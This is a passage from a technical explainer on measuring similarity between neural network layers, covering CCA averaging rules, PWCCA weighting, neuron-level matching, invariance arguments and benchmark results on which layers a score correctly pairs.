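The default makes no difference in the four-number example, because all four correlations are needed to reach 98%. It can matter a great deal in a wide layer. Suppose again that two layers of 500 neurons share 100 directions and are otherwise unrelated. With unlimited data, 100 correlations would be 1 and 400 would be 0, so the plain mean would be 0.2. The first 98 correlations make up 98% of the total, so the thresholded mean would be 1. With 10,000 examples, chance raises the other 400 correlations above 0 and the gap is smaller,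 with a plain mean of about 0.34 and a thresholded mean of about 0.40.

The tutorial avoids the threshold by computing its own average over the full list. According to its documentation, Ecco's CCA function returns the average of all the correlation coefficients, but it actually returns the value labelled "mean" with the default threshold, which leaves out the end of the list.

Bartlett's test, which dates from 1941, chooses the number of correlations by statistical significance. Morcos and colleagues describe it in their appendix as an alternative to their own method. For two layers with $p_1$ and $p_2$ neurons and $n$ examples, the test works as follows:

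1. Start with $k=0$ and suppose that only the first $k$ correlations are real and the rest come from random, normally distributed data.
2. Compute
$$T_k=-\left(n-k-\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1+p_2+1)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\rho_i^2}\right)\log\prod_{i=k+1}^{c}(1-\rho_i^2).$$
3. Compare $T_k$ with a chi-squared distribution with $(p_1-k)(p_2-k)$ degrees of freedom. If $T_k$ is too large to be chance, raise $k$ by one and repeat.
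4. Stop when the remaining correlations are consistent with chance, and average the first $k$.

Our four correlations come from two layers of four neurons each. With 100 examples, the test rejects $k=0$ and $k=1$. At $k=2$, the statistic is 1.9, below the 5% threshold of 9.5, so we keep two correlations and the score is 0.90. If 1,000 examples gave the same four correlations, the statistic at $k=2$ would be 20. The test would then reject $k=2$ and $k=3$ as well, so we would keep all four and the score would be 0.50.

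The score falls with more data because the test keeps any correlation that is unlikely to be due to chance, even if its direction is unimportant. A correlation of 0.1 can be real and still be of little use for understanding the layer. With enough examples, nearly every correlation between two trained layers may pass, which makes the score nearly the same as the plain mean. Morcos and colleagues set the test aside for a different reason, which was the computation needed to repeat it for each $k$.

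The tutorial mentions one more cut-off, the inflection point on a plot of the logarithm of the correlations. This works only if the curve has a clear inflection point.

### Adding up transformed correlations

Huang and colleagues, who compared attention heads by adding up Fisher-transformed correlations, give the transformation as

$$\operatorname{artanh}\rho=\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

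It is common in brain connectivity research, where it makes correlation estimates easier to compare statistically. Huang and colleagues use it only to emphasize strong matches and don't assume it has its usual statistical benefits here.

The transformation is infinite at $\rho=1$, so each correlation is capped just below 1. In the four-number example, the choice of cap determines most of the score. With a cap of 0.999, the perfect correlation contributes 3.8 of a total of 5.1. With a cap of 0.999999, it contributes 7.3 of 8.6. The two weak correlations together add only 0.2.

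Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum tends to rise with the number of directions, which could also affect comparisons within their study. They recorded activations on 400 questions and kept enough directions in each head to explain 99% of its variance. Two heads that kept ten directions each, with every correlation at 0.9, would score 14.7, while two unrelated heads that kept 60 directions each would score more than 20 by chance. The study links the quarter of head pairs with the highest scores, so it could favor the unrelated pair over the similar one. The effect on the published networks depends on how much the number of directions kept varied between heads.

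### Projection weighting, step by step

Morcos and colleagues based PWCCA's weights on the hypothesis that a canonical direction is more important to a layer if it accounts for more of the layer's activations. Let $x_j$ be the $j$-th column of the centered activation matrix $X$. Each column holds one neuron's activations on all the examples.

1. Run CCA and take the canonical directions of layer X, $h_i=Xw_i$, scaled to length 1. Each is a combination of neurons with one value per example. They should be perpendicular to one another already, but Morcos and colleagues orthogonalize them again to remove small numerical errors.
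2. Project each direction onto every original neuron by taking the inner product $\langle h_i,x_j\rangle$. This is large if the neuron is very active along that direction.
3. Add up the absolute values over the neurons:
$$\tilde\alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert.$$
4. Divide each sum by the total of all the sums, which gives weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1.
5. Compute the weighted mean, $\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i$.

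If the sums in step 3 are 12, 6, 1 and 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. The correlations 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 then give

$$0.6\times1.0+0.3\times0.8+0.05\times0.1+0.05\times0.1=0.85.$$

This is much higher than the plain mean of 0.50 because the directions that match well also account for most of the layer's activity. PWCCA can also lower the score. With weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, the same correlations would give 0.18.

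### Why the order of the layers and the scale of the neurons matter

The weights come from layer X alone, so swapping the two layers generally changes the score. In the small example from the section on rescaling, one pair of matching neurons has a correlation of 1 and the other has 0.5. The neurons' standard deviations are 2 and 1 in X, and 2 and 3 in Y. Weighting by X gives $(2\times1+1\times0.5)/3=0.83$, while weighting by Y gives $(2\times1+3\times0.5)/5=0.70$. Morcos and colleagues note in a footnote that their measure is technically a pseudo-distance because it is not symmetric.

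Kornblith and colleagues made PWCCA symmetric by adding the scores from the two orders of the layers. The RDocumentation page for *pwcca*, a function in You's package, describes its output as a symmetric matrix, which the original formula does not produce. PWCCA scores from different programs therefore may not match.

The order matters even more if the layers have different widths. Suppose X has 200 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and Y has 50 neurons that each copy a different neuron in X. CCA returns 50 correlations, all equal to 1, so PWCCA is 1 even if X supplies the weights. The other 150 directions of X don't affect the score, because the weights are divided by their total over only the 50 directions that CCA returns.

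PWCCA depends on the scale of X's neurons. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 multiplies its projections by 10, which gives more weight to the directions it projects onto most strongly. Remixing or rescaling Y's neurons doesn't change the score.

Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as changing even under rotations of the neurons, unlike SVCCA and linear CKA. It changes because step 3 adds absolute values. Suppose a layer varies along two uncorrelated directions with equal variance. One is the activity of a single neuron, and the other is spread equally over 100 neurons. Each of the 100 projections is a tenth as large as the single neuron's, so they add up to ten times as much. If the single-neuron direction has a correlation of 1 and the spread-out one has 0.5, PWCCA is 0.55. If we rotate the neurons so that the direction with a correlation of 1 is the spread-out one and the other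 lies on a single neuron, PWCCA rises to 0.95, even though the variance along each direction and both correlations stay the same.

### Squaring the terms gives explained variance

Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA is one change away from linear regression. If we square both the projections and the correlations, we get

$$\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i'\rho_i^2}{\sum_i\alpha_i'},\qquad \alpha_i'=\sum_j\langle h_i,x_j\rangle^2,$$

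which is the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. Their proof uses matrix traces, but we can also follow a single neuron:

1. Assume that X has no more neurons than Y, so that the directions $h_i$ span the whole of X. Neuron $x_j$ is then the sum of its components $\langle h_i,x_j\rangle h_i$, and its sum of squares is $\sum_i\langle h_i,x_j\rangle^2$.
2. Regression replaces $x_j$ with its projection onto the span of Y. The projection of $h_i$ is $\rho_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is its canonical partner in Y, also of length 1.
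3. The partners are perpendicular to one another, so the projection of $x_j$ has a sum of squares of $\sum_i\langle h_i,x_j\rangle^2\rho_i^2$.
4. Add up over all neurons. The total sum of squares is $\sum_i\alpha_i'$ and the explained part is $\sum_i\alpha_i'\rho_i^2$. Their ratio is the explained variance.

For the layer with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the squared weights are 4 and 1, and the explained variance is $(4\times1+1\times0.25)/5=0.85$, compared with 0.83 for PWCCA. The scores are close in this example because squaring the weights gives the perfect match more influence, while squaring the correlations reduces the weak match's contribution.

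Squaring the projections also removes the dependence on rotation, because rotating the neurons doesn't change a sum of squares. The PWCCA function in Spectre's *Metrics Similarity* squares its projections and bases the weights on explained variance. Weights of 4 and 1 combined with unsquared correlations would give 0.90 for the same layer, which is neither the original PWCCA score nor the explained variance from regression.

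### The evidence for projection weighting

Morcos and colleagues first examined which parts of a layer settle during training. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and recurrent networks on two collections of English text, and used CCA to compare a layer at successive points in training with the same layer at the end. In all the networks, performance reached its final level while many of the correlations were still changing. The researchers inferred that the unsettled directions might be noise the network did not need.

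They then ran CCA between an early point in training and the halfway point, and picked the 100 directions that matched best and the 100 that matched worst. The best-matching directions stayed similar to the layer throughout training, while the worst-matching ones quickly became uncorrelated with it.

This is good evidence that layers contain a stable part and a changing part, and that a plain average mixes the two. It is weaker evidence for PWCCA, because the experiment sorted directions by correlation, not by projection weight. A stable direction could account for little of the layer's activations and so receive a low weight. Calling the changing part noise assumes that the network doesn't use it, but the network could use a direction that keeps changing if the next layer adjusts to it, with no effect on performance.

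Morcos and colleagues tested the weights more directly on pairs of artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 examples. The two layers shared between 20 and 199 signal dimensions, which were rotated in the second layer. The remaining dimensions were weaker noise, drawn separately for each layer. The plain mean fell sharply as the share of signal dimensions fell. PWCCA remained largely robust, according to the researchers, and SVCCA performed between the two.

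The outcome depends on how much weaker the noise is than the signal. Suppose there are 20 signal dimensions and the noise has a tenth of the signal's standard deviation. The plain mean should be about 0.33, mostly from chance correlations among the noise dimensions. PWCCA weights each signal direction nearly four times as heavily as a noise direction, but there are nine times as many noise directions. The signal should therefore get only about 29% of the total weight, for an expected score of about 0.47. Weighting by squared projections instead would give the signal 92% of the weight and raise the score to 0.94. By this calculation, PWCCA only partly protects against noise when there are few signal dimensions.

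The choice of average also affected results on trained networks. In a deeper recurrent network, PWCCA showed lower layers settling before higher ones, but the plain mean gave a noticeably different result. When networks trained on true labels were compared with networks trained on shuffled labels, PWCCA, the plain mean and SVCCA all showed the same broad pattern. However, the plain mean did not show an increase in similarity in the final two layers of the networks trained on true labels, and both the plain mean and SVCCA gave larger distances between networks in the early layers than PWCCA did.

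Morcos and colleagues describe the weighted results as more accurate and the larger distances as overestimates. But nobody knows the true similarity of these layers, so we can tell from the differences that weighting changes the score, but not which score is right. The main PWCCA results on shuffled labels also used a threshold to remove low-variance noise, so the weights alone did not cause the difference from the plain mean.

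### Four scores for the same two layers

The tutorial on notebook.community also applies PWCCA to the two MNIST digit networks from the section on truncation and to random numbers of the same dimensions. The table shows the results alongside the three other scores for the same 500-neuron layers and 10,000 test images.

| Score | Trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.407 | 0.191 |
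| Mean of the top 20 | 0.958 | 0.411 |
| SVCCA, 20 directions kept | 0.733 | 0.035 |
| PWCCA | 0.715 | 0.192 |

The first two rows average different parts of the same list. From their means, we can calculate that the other 480 correlations average 0.38. These make up 96% of the list, so they largely determine the plain mean. The top 20 are high partly because the networks share directions and partly because the researcher picks the highest correlations. This selection also raises the baseline.

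SVCCA also averages 20 correlations, but it first truncates each layer to its leading 20 directions, so it can't search all 500 for the best matches. The score falls from 0.958 to 0.733 because some of the best-matching combinations use directions outside the leading 20 in one or both networks. The baseline falls much further, from 0.411 to 0.035, because CCA has fewer directions to combine.

PWCCA uses the same 500 correlations as the plain mean, so the increase from 0.407 to 0.715 comes entirely from the weights. The more strongly correlated directions must account for more of the first layer's activations than the others do. If the weights were equal within the top 20 directions and equal within the remaining 480, the top 20 would need about 58% of the total weight to produce this score. Their actual share is probably lower, because the more strongly correlated directions among the 480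 probably also have higher weights.

On random numbers, PWCCA almost exactly equals the plain mean, because all the neurons have the same scale and no direction stands out, so the weights are nearly equal. We expect much the same for two unrelated layers with very uneven variances, because chance correlations don't tend to be higher in high-variance directions. PWCCA therefore has nearly the same baseline as the plain mean, unlike SVCCA.

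SVCCA and PWCCA give similar scores for the trained networks, but this depends on keeping 20 directions in SVCCA. Keeping 10 or 100 would change the SVCCA score but not the PWCCA score. The tutorial describes this as an advantage of PWCCA, although in its results SVCCA separates the trained networks most clearly from the random numbers.

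## Comparing single neurons or whole subspaces

Every averaging rule in the previous section starts from canonical directions, each of which can mix all the neurons in a layer. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that any neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other. A neuron-level comparison matches individual neurons to find such counterparts. CCA compares subspaces, which contain everything the layers can express through linear combinations of their neurons. The two kinds of comparison can give opposite results for the same layers.

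### Two neurons rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose layer X has two uncorrelated neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with equal variance. Layer Y contains the same activity rotated by 45 degrees:

$$y_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

We can recover $x_1$ as $(y_1-y_2)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2$ as $(y_1+y_2)/\sqrt2$, so the layers have the same span and a mean CCA of 1. But each neuron of Y has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with each neuron of X. The best one-to-one matching pairs $y_1$ with $x_1$ and $y_2$ with $x_2$, for an average correlation of 0.71.

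The gap is larger in wider layers. If a rotation spreads each of 512 such neurons equally over all the new ones, each old neuron has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044, with each new one, while mean CCA is still 1.

Neuron matching can also give a higher score than mean CCA, because it counts a shared signal once for every neuron that carries it, while CCA counts the signal only once. Suppose two layers have 100 neurons each, and every neuron is the sum of one signal that both layers share and its own independent noise with a tenth of the signal's variance. Any neuron in one layer then has a correlation of $1/1.1=0.91$ with any neuron in the other, so every one-to-one matching scores 0.91. With unlimited data, CCA finds one correlation near 1 and 99 correlations of zero, so mean CCA is 0.01.

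### Looking for each neuron's counterpart

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared neurons directly, two years before SVCCA. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies started from different random weights and reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For convolutional layers, the researchers treated each filter as one neuron and each position in each image as an example. They then computed the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another, and paired the neurons in two ways:

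- A semi-matching gives each neuron in the first network its most correlated partner in the second. Several neurons can share a partner.
- A matching uses each neuron exactly once and maximizes the sum of the correlations. Its total can't exceed that of the semi-matching, because it has to satisfy an extra constraint.

In the first layer, the best correlations were close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. The two methods paired most neurons with the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons to represent the same subspace. If one network represents human faces with six filters and the other with five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner.

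Correlation could miss nonlinear relationships, so the matching was repeated with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about another's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Many neurons had no good partner, especially in the middle of the network. To test whether a group of neurons could match a neuron that no single partner could, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from all the neurons in the same layer of the other. They added a penalty that pushes most of the map's weights to zero, and varied the strength of the penalty.

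| Layer | Filters | No partner with a correlation above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Lowest prediction error at any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In the first two layers, a few neurons were enough for each prediction. In the first layer, a map that used an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction had an error of 0.235. In the second, an average of 2.5 neurons did nearly as well as all 256. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers mix a local code, in which single neurons recur across networks, with a slightly distributed code, in which small groups of neurons span similar subspaces but the individual neurons differ.

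The results for the deeper layers are harder to interpret. The strongest penalty gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer, so errors of 0.4 or more mean that even the full linear map predicted little. The subspaces may really differ, or the maps may have been fitted poorly. In every layer, the map without a penalty did worse than one with a mild penalty. On the data used for fitting, that can't happen if the optimization has finished, so either the optimization stopped too early or the maps overfitted. Li and colleagues also mention poor optimization as a possible explanation.

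The cut-off of 0.5 is fairly strict. If we randomly rotate a layer of 384 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, each old neuron's best correlation with a new one is about 0.15, so a correlation of 0.4 in the fourth layer would count as no match despite being well above this level. In a layer of 96 neurons, this value is about 0.25, yet 83% of the neurons in the first layer had a partner above 0.5. This suggests that training favors particular neurons in that layer, not just a particular subspace. However, real neurons within a layer are correlated, which can raise the level after rotation, as the shared-signal example shows. A fairer test would randomly rotate one network's recorded activations and repeat the matching.

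Neuron matching has a much lower null baseline than CCA because it can't combine neurons to fit chance correlations. For two unrelated layers of 500 neurons with roughly normal activations, the average best correlation is about 0.03 on 10,000 examples and 0.10 on 1,000. Mean CCA is 0.19 and 0.64 in the same cases.

One-to-one matching also leaves some neurons out when the layers differ in width. Khosla and Williams propose an alternative in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), a metric meant to capture the tuning of single neurons (which inputs each one responds to). A soft matching can divide a neuron among several partners. If one layer has six face filters and the other has five, each of the six distributes a sixth of the total weight and each of the five receives a fifth, so every filter has a partner. For layers of equal width, some one-to-one matching is always at least as good as any soft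 one, so the best score in the 45-degree example is still 0.71.

### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of neurons that span the same subspace. A group in one layer matches a group in the other if each neuron in either group is within a tolerance, $\epsilon$, of a linear combination of the neurons in the other group. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the part of a neuron's activation vector that the other group can't reproduce may have at most half the vector's length, and so at most a quarter of its sum of squares.

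The union of two matches is also a match, so there is one largest match that contains all the others. An algorithm finds it by elimination:

1. Start with all the neurons in both layers.
2. Remove every neuron of X that the remaining neurons of Y can't reproduce within the tolerance.
3. Remove every neuron of Y that the remaining neurons of X can't reproduce.
4. Repeat until no more neurons drop out. The score, called maximum matching similarity, is the share of all neurons that remain.

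In the four-example layers from the first section, X has neurons $e_1$ and $e_2$, and Y has neurons $e_1$ and $f$, where $f$ is at 60 degrees to $e_2$. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the algorithm removes $e_2$ and then $f$. The two copies of $e_1$ remain, so the score is 0.5.

If Y's neurons are instead $e_1+f$ and $e_1-f$, the algorithm again removes $e_2$. With only $e_1$ left in X, neither neuron of Y is close enough, because its $f$ component is 71% of its length. The algorithm removes both, which leaves $e_1$ with nothing to match, so the score is 0. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.5 in both cases. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists maximum matching similarity as invariant to invertible linear transformations, but this remixing is such a transformation and it changes the score.

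A small change in the tolerance can also make the maximum matching similarity jump. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons share 90 directions, and every neuron has 10% of its variance in directions that the other layer lacks. With unlimited data, mean CCA is 0.9. The part of each neuron that the other layer can't reproduce has a relative length of $\sqrt{0.1}$, about 0.32, so raising the tolerance from 0.30 to 0.35 moves the maximum matching similarity from 0 to 1.

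Wang and colleagues applied the method to VGG and ResNet image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, comparing networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The score was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output, which they attribute to the networks receiving the same images and, when accurate, producing similar outputs. Even in these layers, few small groups of neurons matched, so the similarity did not come from individual neurons or small sets of them.

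They ask whether the networks really learn different representations or whether their measure is a poor one. The scores alone can't settle this, since the examples above show that a near-zero score can occur with a mean CCA of 0.9 if the tolerance is strict enough. At loose tolerances, the measure can instead overstate similarity. It uses raw activations without centering, so nonzero means can create the false similarity described in the section on centering. In wide layers of ReLU neurons with standard normal inputs, a tolerance above about 0.83 would match all the neurons even if the layers were unrelated.

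Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, replied with an example in which the match is 0 although the two representations are isomorphic as vector spaces. He concludes that the measure may well be uninformative. But isomorphism is a very weak standard, because any two subspaces of the same dimension are isomorphic, including the spans of two unrelated tables of random numbers. The canonical correlations are better evidence against the measure, because they show whether the layers vary together on the same inputs.

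### What 25 directions can replace

Raghu and colleagues' main evidence for subspaces, described in the section on truncation, is a network that needed only 25 SVCCA directions to be nearly as accurate as with all 512 neurons of a layer. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, they tested whether a few neurons could replace the best directions by projecting a layer onto its top directions and then onto the individual neurons that contributed most to them. In the first fully connected layer, even 100 neurons gave lower accuracy than the top 20 directions. They infer that each direction is spread over five or more neurons on average.

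In a smaller experiment, Raghu and colleagues trained two networks with one input and four outputs to reproduce simple functions. The most active neurons in the two networks responded quite differently, but the top SVCCA directions were almost identical. Projecting a 200-neuron layer onto 30 of these directions gave nearly the same output as the full layer.

These experiments show that a few individual neurons are a poor substitute for the top directions, but the experiments are weaker evidence about what single neurons do. The comparison inherently favors directions, because 25 directions can combine the activations of all 512 neurons rather than just 25 of them.

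A result of this kind is also partly inevitable for the last hidden layer. In a ten-class network, the ten outputs before conversion to probabilities are linear combinations of that layer's neurons, plus constants. Keeping those ten combinations preserves the outputs exactly, whatever the neurons represent. Two accurate networks produce similar outputs, so SVCCA should rank these combinations highly. The same guarantee doesn't apply to earlier layers, because nonlinear steps separate them from the output.

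Neurons can have clear individual roles even when the directions useful for a task are each spread over many neurons. Suppose each of 500 neurons detects a different visual feature, and each of ten outputs averages 50 of them. Ten directions are enough for the task, and each is spread over 50 neurons. To find out whether a second network contains the same 500 detectors, we would have to match individual neurons between the networks, because accuracy after projection depends only on the subspace.

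### How preprocessing changes the unit of comparison

A neuron-level comparison has to come before the singular value decomposition that SVCCA uses for truncation. After that step, each column is a principal direction that can mix every neuron in the layer, so matching columns one to one no longer compares neurons. Rotating the neurons doesn't change these directions, so the matching gives the same result for a layer and for any rotation of it. If we scale the 45-degree example so that $x_1$ has more variance than $x_2$ before the rotation, both layers have the same principal directions, and matching them gives 1.

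We can convert a truncated layer back to one column per neuron by multiplying the kept directions by their singular values and by the matching rows of $V^{\mathsf T}$. Each column then contains only the part of that neuron's activations that lies in the retained subspace. If we keep only one direction, all the columns are multiples of it, and any two that still vary have a correlation of 1 or −1.

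Raghu and colleagues explain in their appendix that truncation helps remove low-magnitude noise and directions or neurons that are constantly zero. Deleting a neuron that never varies leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, because the neuron adds nothing to the layer's span after centering. Deleting a low-variance direction, however, can remove information carried by very active neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, $s+e$ and $s-e$, where the shared signal $s$ has a variance of 1 and $e$, which is uncorrelated with it, has a variance of 0.005. The neurons have a correlation of 0.99, and their difference makes up 0.5% of the layer's variance. Truncating the layer's subspace at 99% of the variance discards this difference, although the next layer may depend on it. A filter that drops low-variance neurons would keep both neurons, but it can remove a signal that truncation keeps. This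 happens when a thousand neurons carry the same signal with a variance of 0.001 each, because together they form one direction with a variance of 1.

Silent neurons can still lower a score if a program divides by the layer's original width. A layer with 112 silent neurons out of 512 would then score 0.78 against itself. In neuron matching, a silent neuron's correlation is undefined, and replacing it with zero lowers the average in the same way.

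### Which transformations a score should ignore

The choice between neurons and subspaces depends on which changes to a layer should count as differences. The measures respond to changes in one layer as follows:

| Change to one layer | Neuron matching | Linear CKA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying each neuron by its own positive factor | Same | Can change | Same |
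| Rotating the neurons | Can change | Same | Same |
| Any other invertible linear transformation | Can change | Can change | Same |

Raghu and colleagues defend the last column by noting that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear transformation. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for comparing spans.

This argument covers how the next layer uses the activations, but not how the network produces them. In the 45-degree example, $y_2$ is negative whenever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. If the neurons of X are ReLUs, no layer of ReLUs can produce Y, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Reordering the neurons or multiplying them by positive factors doesn't make any activation negative. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately therefore makes single neurons special in a way that isn't visible in the next layer's weights.

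Kornblith and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that a score should ignore rotations but not every invertible linear transformation, because training by gradient descent is indifferent only to rotations. We can see why by training a linear readout with weights $w$ on a fixed layer $X$ to reduce its squared error:

1. The outputs are $Xw$. Let $r$ be the vector of errors, one for each example.
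2. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta X^{\mathsf T}r$, and so changes the outputs by $-\eta XX^{\mathsf T}r$.
3. If we replace the layer with $XA$, a step from the same outputs changes them by $-\eta XAA^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}r$.
4. The two changes are equal if $AA^{\mathsf T}$ is the identity, which is true of rotations and reflections. If $A$ shrinks a direction to a tenth of its size, the outputs change along that direction 100 times more slowly.

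The result therefore depends on scale if training stops early. The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ in the second step contains the similarities between examples that linear CKA compares. Kornblith and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear networks that start from Gaussian random weights, where a fixed rotation of the activations doesn't change the distribution of training paths but other linear transformations generally do. They also take the popularity of batch normalization, which rescales activations, as a sign that scale affects training.

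Li and colleagues found independent evidence that scale is not arbitrary. The average activation varied considerably between neurons within a network, but the distribution of these averages was almost identical across networks. If each neuron's scale were arbitrary, we would have little reason to expect the distributions to match.

Kornblith and colleagues' argument favors rotation for plain gradient descent, but not in every case. Adam, a widely used training method, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so a rotation can change its path. A researcher who wants to know what a linear readout could extract from a layer, given enough training, has good reason to ignore scale, as CCA does.

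### What the outputs say about the last layer

Another way to choose the invariance is to ask which changes to a representation leave a model's predictions the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for a family of models that includes many classifiers and next-token language models. Such a model turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, its last representation, and has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible label or token $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)^{\mathsf T}g(y))$.

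If two models give the same probabilities for every input, their last representations must be linearly related:

1. Choose a reference label $y_0$. In each model, the log probability of $y$ minus that of $y_0$ equals $f(x)^{\mathsf T}(g(y)-g(y_0))$.
2. Choose as many other labels as $f(x)$ has dimensions, and put their difference vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ into the columns of a square matrix, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second.
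3. The probabilities are equal, so $L^{\mathsf T}f(x)=L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)$ for every input.
4. If $L$ has an inverse, $f(x)=L^{-\mathsf T}L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)$.

The last step requires more labels than dimensions, and difference vectors that span the whole space. GPT-2 easily meets the first requirement because it has about 50,000 tokens and its representations have thousands of dimensions. If the representations also span the whole space, the linear map is invertible and mean CCA is 1.

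This result supports ignoring invertible linear transformations in the last layer, because the outputs determine the representation only up to such a transformation. It doesn't imply that individual neurons match. The representations of two models with identical outputs could differ by a 45-degree rotation, and the best one-to-one matching of their neurons could then give a correlation of only 0.71.

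Real models never have exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have nearly equal outputs, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and still have dissimilar representations. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are equal. They construct two models that give most of the probability to the same label but arrange the labels differently in space. As the vectors $g(y)$ get longer, both models become more confident. The tiny probabilities of the other labels then hardly affect the divergence, although they still reflect the different arrangements. In a numerical example, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while mean CCA stayed at about 0.001.

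A similar rearrangement occurred in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional last representations. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, but their mean CCA was 0.55, so similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. Their outputs were not nearly equal, however, because the KL divergence was about 1.1.

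The score of 0.55 also indicates less similarity than it seems to. If all images of a class were at the same point, the comparison would effectively have only ten examples, however many images the researchers used. Two random arrangements of ten points in two dimensions have an expected mean CCA of about 0.40. Real classes are not single points, but much of the score could come from the small number of classes.

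Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that a different measure of closeness does guarantee a high mean CCA. A model's logits are the numbers $f(x)^{\mathsf T}g(y)$ before their conversion to probabilities. Let $d^2$ be the average squared distance between the two models' logit vectors, after centering each model's vectors $g(y)$ over the labels. If the representations have $m$ dimensions, then

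$$\text{mean CCA}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their $m$ leading principal directions. With $m=50$, $d^2=0.5$ and $\mu_m=0.1$, mean CCA must be at least 0.9. If $\mu_m$ is 0.01 instead, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. CCA counts every direction equally, so even a small difference in logits can ruin the match along a low-variance direction.

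KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if every label's probability is always at least some minimum $\tau>0$. In that case, $d^2$ is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. For $\tau=0.001$, that factor is about 190,000, so guaranteeing $d^2\le0.5$ requires a KL divergence below 0.000003. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens must give at least one token a probability of 0.00002 or less, which makes the factor even larger.

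The difference matters in distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimize the KL divergence and others to minimize the absolute or squared difference between their logits and the teacher's. The table shows each student's accuracy and the mean CCA between its last representation and the teacher's.

| Data | Training target | Accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher |
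|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic, 7 classes | Logits, absolute | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic, 7 classes | Logits, squared | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Logits, absolute | 0.492 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Logits, squared | 0.493 | 0.763 |

On the synthetic data, accuracy does not reveal the difference in representation. A third experiment used images of birds and tested whether a linear readout could recover attributes such as crest color, which the teacher's representation encoded. For students trained on KL divergence, the readout did only slightly better than chance, about 3%. Students trained on logits kept much more of this information but were somewhat less accurate at naming the birds.

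These guarantees apply only to the last representation, and only when both models have the same number of dimensions there. Extending them to earlier layers, where researchers use CCA most, would first require proving that the outputs constrain those layers too, which is still an open problem.

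## Whether the scores find the layers that should match

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained layers, so we can't check a score against it. Researchers construct cases where they have good reason to expect one pair of layers to be more alike than another, and count how often the score is higher for that pair. The results depend heavily on the kind of network and on what the researchers take as the right answer.

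### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. The copies have the same design, so the most similar layer should be the one in the same position. Excluding the output layer, there are nine candidates, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

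The section on rescaling gave results for the same test on translation Transformers, measured at the start of each sublayer. The table adds results from two later points, after the attention or feed-forward operation and after the sublayer adds its output to its input. All values are percentages of correct matches, and random guessing would be right 8% of the time.

| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers, after the operation | Transformers, after the addition |
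|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, plain average | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, average of squares | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
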